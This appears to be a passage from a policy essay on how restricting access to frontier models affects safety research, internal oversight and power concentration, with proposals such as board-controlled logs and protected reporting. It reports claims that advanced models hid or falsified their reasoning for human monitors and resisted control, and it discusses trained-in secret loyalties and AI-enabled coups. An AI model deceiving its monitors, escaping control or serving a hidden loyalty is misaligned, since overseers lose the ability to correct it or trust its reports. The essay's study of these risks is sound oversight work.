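A model is a poor second party for requests from copies of itself, because whatever misleads one copy may mislead the other. The reviewer should therefore be a different model, and it should not be able to approve an export of weights. It could pass those requests, and any that looked unusual, to a person. If it passed on 2% of the 2,000 daily requests in the earlier example, one person could review all 40 within a working day, at ten minutes each.

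## What happens to safety research and oversight when fewer people have access

Compartments can also shut out the people who would notice that a model is dangerous, or that somebody is using it badly. The claim that strict access rules make AI development less safe covers three different harms:

- safety researchers lose the newest models and have to study old ones
- too few employees know about a bad decision to object to it
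- a small group has a powerful system to itself

Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, a company could give every safety researcher the newest model and still let its chief executive run thousands of copies without anyone else knowing why.

### What safety researchers need

Most safety research needs more access to a model than a chat interface gives. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, lists what else is needed: fine-tuning, activations, earlier versions, the base model (the pretrained model before post-training) and information about how the developer trained the model. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), the interfaces that companies then offered to outsiders lacked the depth and flexibility for much of this work. Researchers inside a company need the same things,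 so if the company narrows their access to the clusters, it has to provide each of these things in another way.

| Research task | What it needs | Can a restricted interface provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what a model could do if someone got past its refusals | A version without safeguards | Yes, but the answers themselves may be dangerous |
| Finding when a bad habit began | Intermediate checkpoints | Yes, if the company keeps them and researchers know they exist |
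| Separating the effects of pretraining and post-training | The base model | Yes |
| Training a flawed model on purpose to study it | Fine-tuning | Mostly, if the company's machines do the training |
| Checking for signs that a model recognises a test | Activations | Yes, for standard measurements |
| Inventing a new way to examine a model | The researcher's own code running beside the weights | Only partly |
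| Judging whether training rewarded a dangerous habit | Training data, scoring rules and the reasons behind them | No, because this is knowledge about the model |

Interpretability researchers have the strongest case for more access than an interface provides, and *Beyond Release* (2025) gives their field as an example of research that often requires access to the weights. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much each of a layer's 10,000 numbers contributed to a refusal. If her interface lets her change only one number at a time, she needs 10,000 runs. A program running in the protected environment that holds the weights can estimate all 10,000 contributions in a single backward pass, the calculation used in training to work out how to adjust each weight. She therefore needs permission to run her own code in that environment, but she doesn't need her own copy of the weights.

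The need in the last row of the table is harder to meet. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, Buck and Anders consider the details of alignment training the most important thing that employees know and outsiders don't. Their example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values and about which companies have published little. A safety researcher could query a model all day without learning that the program that scored its outputs during training had rewarded the habit that worries her. Information tents therefore threaten safety research more than restrictions on files do, and a company that uses tents should admit at least one safety researcher to each.

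### Studying last season's model

Safety staff who lose access to the newest model can continue their research on an older one, but the results may not carry over. Anthropic has deliberately tried to train misaligned models to see how easily misalignment could arise by accident. In experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 models, small changes to its normal training did not readily produce a model with coherent or subtle bad goals. But Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the greater ability of its newer model, Mythos Preview, "significantly limits our confidence that these findings will generalize".

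Researchers also use models as assistants, so an older model slows their work. *Model access for third-parties*, a LessWrong post from mid-2026, illustrates this with figures from a forecasting model. It compares how much faster software research goes with the best internal model and with one from three months earlier:

| Forecast date | Speed-up from the newest model | Speed-up from a model three months older | Ratio |
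|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | About 2 times | 1.4 |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 9 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 20 |

The individual numbers are very speculative, and according to the post, they probably overstate the gap for people who do other kinds of research. But the post is right that if progress accelerates, a fixed delay sets people back further each year. A three-month wait that a safety team can tolerate now could later leave it far behind the colleagues whose work it is supposed to check.

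The post is mainly about researchers outside the companies. A reader replied that safety staff at the leading company could also lose access if the company restricts its best model to a shrinking group, "possibly in a secret silo". The reader expected companies to build secure interfaces for fine-tuning because they will want to rely less on trusting employees. Outsiders could then use those interfaces too. The reader thought the extra risk would be small if there were one outsider with access for every five employees.

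Governments can exclude safety staff as well. According to RUSI, the US directive of 12 June 2026 covered "foreign national Anthropic employees". The ban therefore applied to foreign alignment researchers as well as foreign customers. A company that depends on a few specialists could suddenly lose part of its safety team.

Safeguards can hinder researchers even when they have access to the model they need. In comments on the LessWrong post, one researcher wrote that cyber safeguards had been "a huge issue" for work on AI control, which develops ways to use a model safely even if it may be misaligned. Another said Fable often refused questions about strategy. Others had no trouble, so these complaints don't show how common the problem is. Still, a company that applies its public safeguards to the staff version should expect some of its own safety research to stop.

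*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes a way to limit this damage. A company could let many people use the whole model and check their permission only when a request touches a dangerous subject. If 1,000 employees use a model and 30 of them study biological weapons, the other 970 don't need to apply for permission. This works less well for testers, since most of their requests are deliberately dangerous. They need someone who can quickly grant them an exemption for the whole project. OpenAI moved safety work to its new environments first, which shows that a company can give such requests priority.

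### Who knows enough to object

Employees outside the safety team may also recognize that a decision is bad, but only if they know about it. Anthropic has published unusually specific rules on what its staff may see.

| Document | Who receives the fuller version |
|---|---|
| Frontier Safety Roadmap, unredacted | All full-time employees |
| Risk reports, unredacted | At least 200 employees |
| Risk reports, with minimal redactions | All staff with regular clearance |
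| Text removed from the public assessment of Mythos Preview | An internal Stress-Testing Team and technical employees more broadly |

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, also receive the unredacted roadmap and risk reports. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, requires Anthropic to get an outside review if a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. The company's leaders decide whether the public version leaves out too much, but according to the policy, the 200 employees with the full text can object.

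The number 200 is better than it may seem. Suppose each person who knows about a dangerous decision has a 1% chance of recognising the danger and objecting, and a 0.1% chance of leaking the information. The formula used earlier for compromised accounts gives both results:

| People who know | Chance that at least one objects | Chance that at least one leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
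| 2,000 | Almost 100% | 86% |

Going from five people to 200 adds 82 percentage points to the chance of an objection and about 18 to the chance of a leak. Going from 200 to 2,000 adds 13 points to the chance of an objection and 68 to the chance of a leak. These figures use invented rates and assume that people judge independently, which colleagues don't, since they may share the same hopes for the company and own its shares. If executives choose the 200, they may leave out the people most likely to object, and Anthropic's commitment has no rule for choosing them. But a leaked risk report does much less harm than leaked weights, so a company can reasonably share the report with hundreds of people while letting only dozens copy the model.

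A weakness of this arrangement is that employees may not read the full reasoning until colleagues have used the model for weeks. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. When it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report before sending it to the board. The board and the trust have to approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with other developers' risks.

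Companies do not yet seem to keep much information from their technical staff. Buck and Anders guess that joining a frontier company would be about as useful to a well-connected safety researcher as getting the information available outside the company 2.5 months early. They also guess that becoming a technical employee would close more than half the information gap between such a researcher and the company's chief executive. Both estimates come from one organisation, although the first matches the median answer from company staff they asked.

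By Buck and Anders' account, OpenAI kept the advance behind o1 secret for ten months, and its method, reinforcement learning on written reasoning, proved very important for safety. Staff who weren't told about the method could not have studied its dangers during those months. Buck and Anders expect secrecy to grow if one company gets far enough ahead that it no longer has to release its best models to compete. Mistakes could do the most damage in that period, and employees would know less about each other's projects than at any other time.

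### What employees told Axios

Some employees think the companies are already close to that point. The staff doubts mentioned earlier about releasing new models come from an Axios report of 24 November, in which Mills cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that some models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors.

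Several employees told Mills that executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were. Researchers feared that executives would put profits first. Some insiders thought the technical problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed to its delayed pretraining run and acknowledged that the hardest safety work had yet to be done.

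Mills names none of the worried employees and gives no measurements. Readers can't tell how many of the sources work at each company, how often a model escaped control, or what share of staff agree. Alarmed employees also have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. The report is good evidence of a serious dispute, but readers can infer little from it about how dangerous the models are.

These employees could dispute the companies' plans because they knew something about the unreleased models, which shows why broad knowledge matters. At a company that restricted information more tightly, most of them might have known only that a project existed, or not even that. They may have spoken to Axios because they found the internal channels inadequate, though Mills does not report whether they had tried them.

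If the companies kept their most capable models internal and sold only products built with them, those models would also remain under the control of the executives whom some employees distrust.

### Exclusive use of a powerful model

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that exclusive access could help a very small group take over a country, even an established democracy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

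1. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and those others can refuse.
2. Advanced AI systems could do much of that work, so the group would need far fewer human supporters.
3. If AI speeds up AI research, one developer could pull well ahead of everyone else.
4. A few executives or government officials could then control abilities that nobody else has, in planning, persuasion, weapons design and cyberattack.
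5. They could use these abilities to gain more power until they were strong enough to take over.

Suppose a chief executive can use 10,000 GPUs and a version of the model without safeguards. At eight GPUs per copy, the executive could run 1,250 copies. Running all 168 hours of the week, they would provide as many working hours as 5,250 people with 40-hour weeks. Some people on a human staff of that size would object, resign or tell a friend, but copies trained to help with any request might all comply.

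Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn of secret loyalties, in which someone trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. Compartments could make this easier if only a handful of people can inspect the training data.

The third step may be the weakest, because the leading developers are usually only slightly ahead of one another. A company with a small lead could still do harm, but its rivals and the government would have models of similar strength to defend themselves. The gap between companies and the public may be larger. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Having such a model doesn't by itself give anyone political power, but the proof shows that a company's staff can already have abilities that outsiders lack.

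Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose security that stops even senior executives from getting unauthorised access to models without safeguards. They also want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no group has sole access, and to disclose how they use their computing power and what their models can do. They propose that auditors check models for secret loyalties.

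Anthropic similarly recommends that, once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, every developer should be able to argue convincingly that even the insiders with the most access could not use its models for catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", but does not promise to follow the recommendation if other developers don't. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says it is plausible that Anthropic's models will fully automate or dramatically speed up such research as soon as early 2027. The company's existing security promise still does not cover sophisticated insiders.

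Giving everyone the unrestricted model would prevent exclusive access but make catastrophic misuse more likely. If 3,000 employees could use a version without safeguards and one in 10,000 would attempt something catastrophic in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would be 26%. With 20 users the chance would be 0.2%, although those 20 might include the executives whom the rules are meant to restrain. A company can address both concerns by sharing a version with safeguards widely and letting nobody use the unrestricted version alone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want to share capabilities, which does not require giving people models that comply with any request.

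A government rule that only state officials may use a model could reduce theft and still produce the concentration of power that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that if officials can use risk measures as political leverage over companies, people should also judge access restrictions by their effect on democratic accountability.

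### Arrangements that might answer the objections

A company has several ways to keep its files closely guarded without keeping everyone ignorant, but none of them deals with all three harms.

| Arrangement | Safety researchers shut out | Too few people able to object | Exclusive use by a small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge, narrow file access | Helps them know what to request | Helps most | Helps a little |
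| Guaranteed places for safety staff | Helps most | Helps somewhat | Provides some witnesses |
| Logs that no single executive controls | Little effect | Provides evidence | Helps most |
| Protected reporting | Lets them complain about lost access | Helps people who already know something | Helps if somebody has seen the misuse |

*Broad knowledge with narrow file access* would mean that most technical staff know which models exist, what they can do, who uses them and what went wrong in tests. They would not need the weights or the training recipe. Anthropic does something close to this with its risk reports, and it could send staff a short notice when a new model enters internal use instead of waiting for the next report. A safety researcher would learn from the notice which checkpoint to ask for, but not how the chief executive uses the model privately.

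*Guaranteed places* would protect safety staff's access when places are scarce. A company that follows RAND's limit of 100 people running their own code on the weights could reserve 20 of those places for safety research. This would not increase the risk of theft if safety staff are as trustworthy as anyone else. Adding 20 places to the 100 would raise the yearly chance of a compromised account from 9.5% to 11.3%, assuming the 0.1% rate used earlier. The guarantee should include a date as well as a number, because a place that opens three months after the capability team starts work is much less useful.

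Choosing who gets those places is harder. *Beyond Release* warns that selecting people by priority field may miss contributions nobody foresaw. The company could keep five of the 20 places for anyone on its staff with a good proposal. It should also prevent the head of a research team from removing a safety researcher who criticises that team's model, because researchers who could lose access for their criticism have a reason to keep quiet.

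*Logs outside any one executive's control* would most directly address secret use by company leaders. The scheduling software could send each record to two stores, one run by the security team and the other by someone who answers to the board, so that no manager could delete both. The second store would need to show who started each job, which model it used, whether the safeguards were on, and how many GPUs it took, but not the text of anyone's conversations.

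A reviewer could then expose the hypothetical chief executive by comparing the number of GPUs in use with the number assigned to approved projects. If a company has 50,000 GPUs in use and its approved projects account for 40,000, somebody has to explain the other 10,000. The check fails if the executive can invent a plausible project, so the reviewer also needs to ask the people supposedly working on it. Anthropic has not explained who could switch off its planned "eyes on everything" records.

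*Protected reporting* lets employees raise concerns about what they find. Under Anthropic's policy, employees can report noncompliance anonymously and have more than one possible recipient. If the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, the recipients must include a board member. The board gets an update every quarter. The company promises to protect employees who report from retaliation, and says non-disparagement agreements will not stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. California's SB 53 adds legal protection for some employees who report catastrophic risks.

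The main limit of Anthropic's reporting policy is what counts as noncompliance. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, pointed out that an earlier version was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. An employee may believe that a new model is too dangerous for internal use, but if the right people approved it through the proper procedure, nobody has broken the policy. The company could let staff report serious safety concerns even when nobody has broken a rule.

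Anthropic's policy also has no rule for complaints about the chief executive, though it has one for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company has to alert the board promptly only after it has investigated a report itself and found it substantiated. An employee who found those 10,000 missing GPUs would need a way to reach the board directly, and the board would need its own access to the second set of logs.
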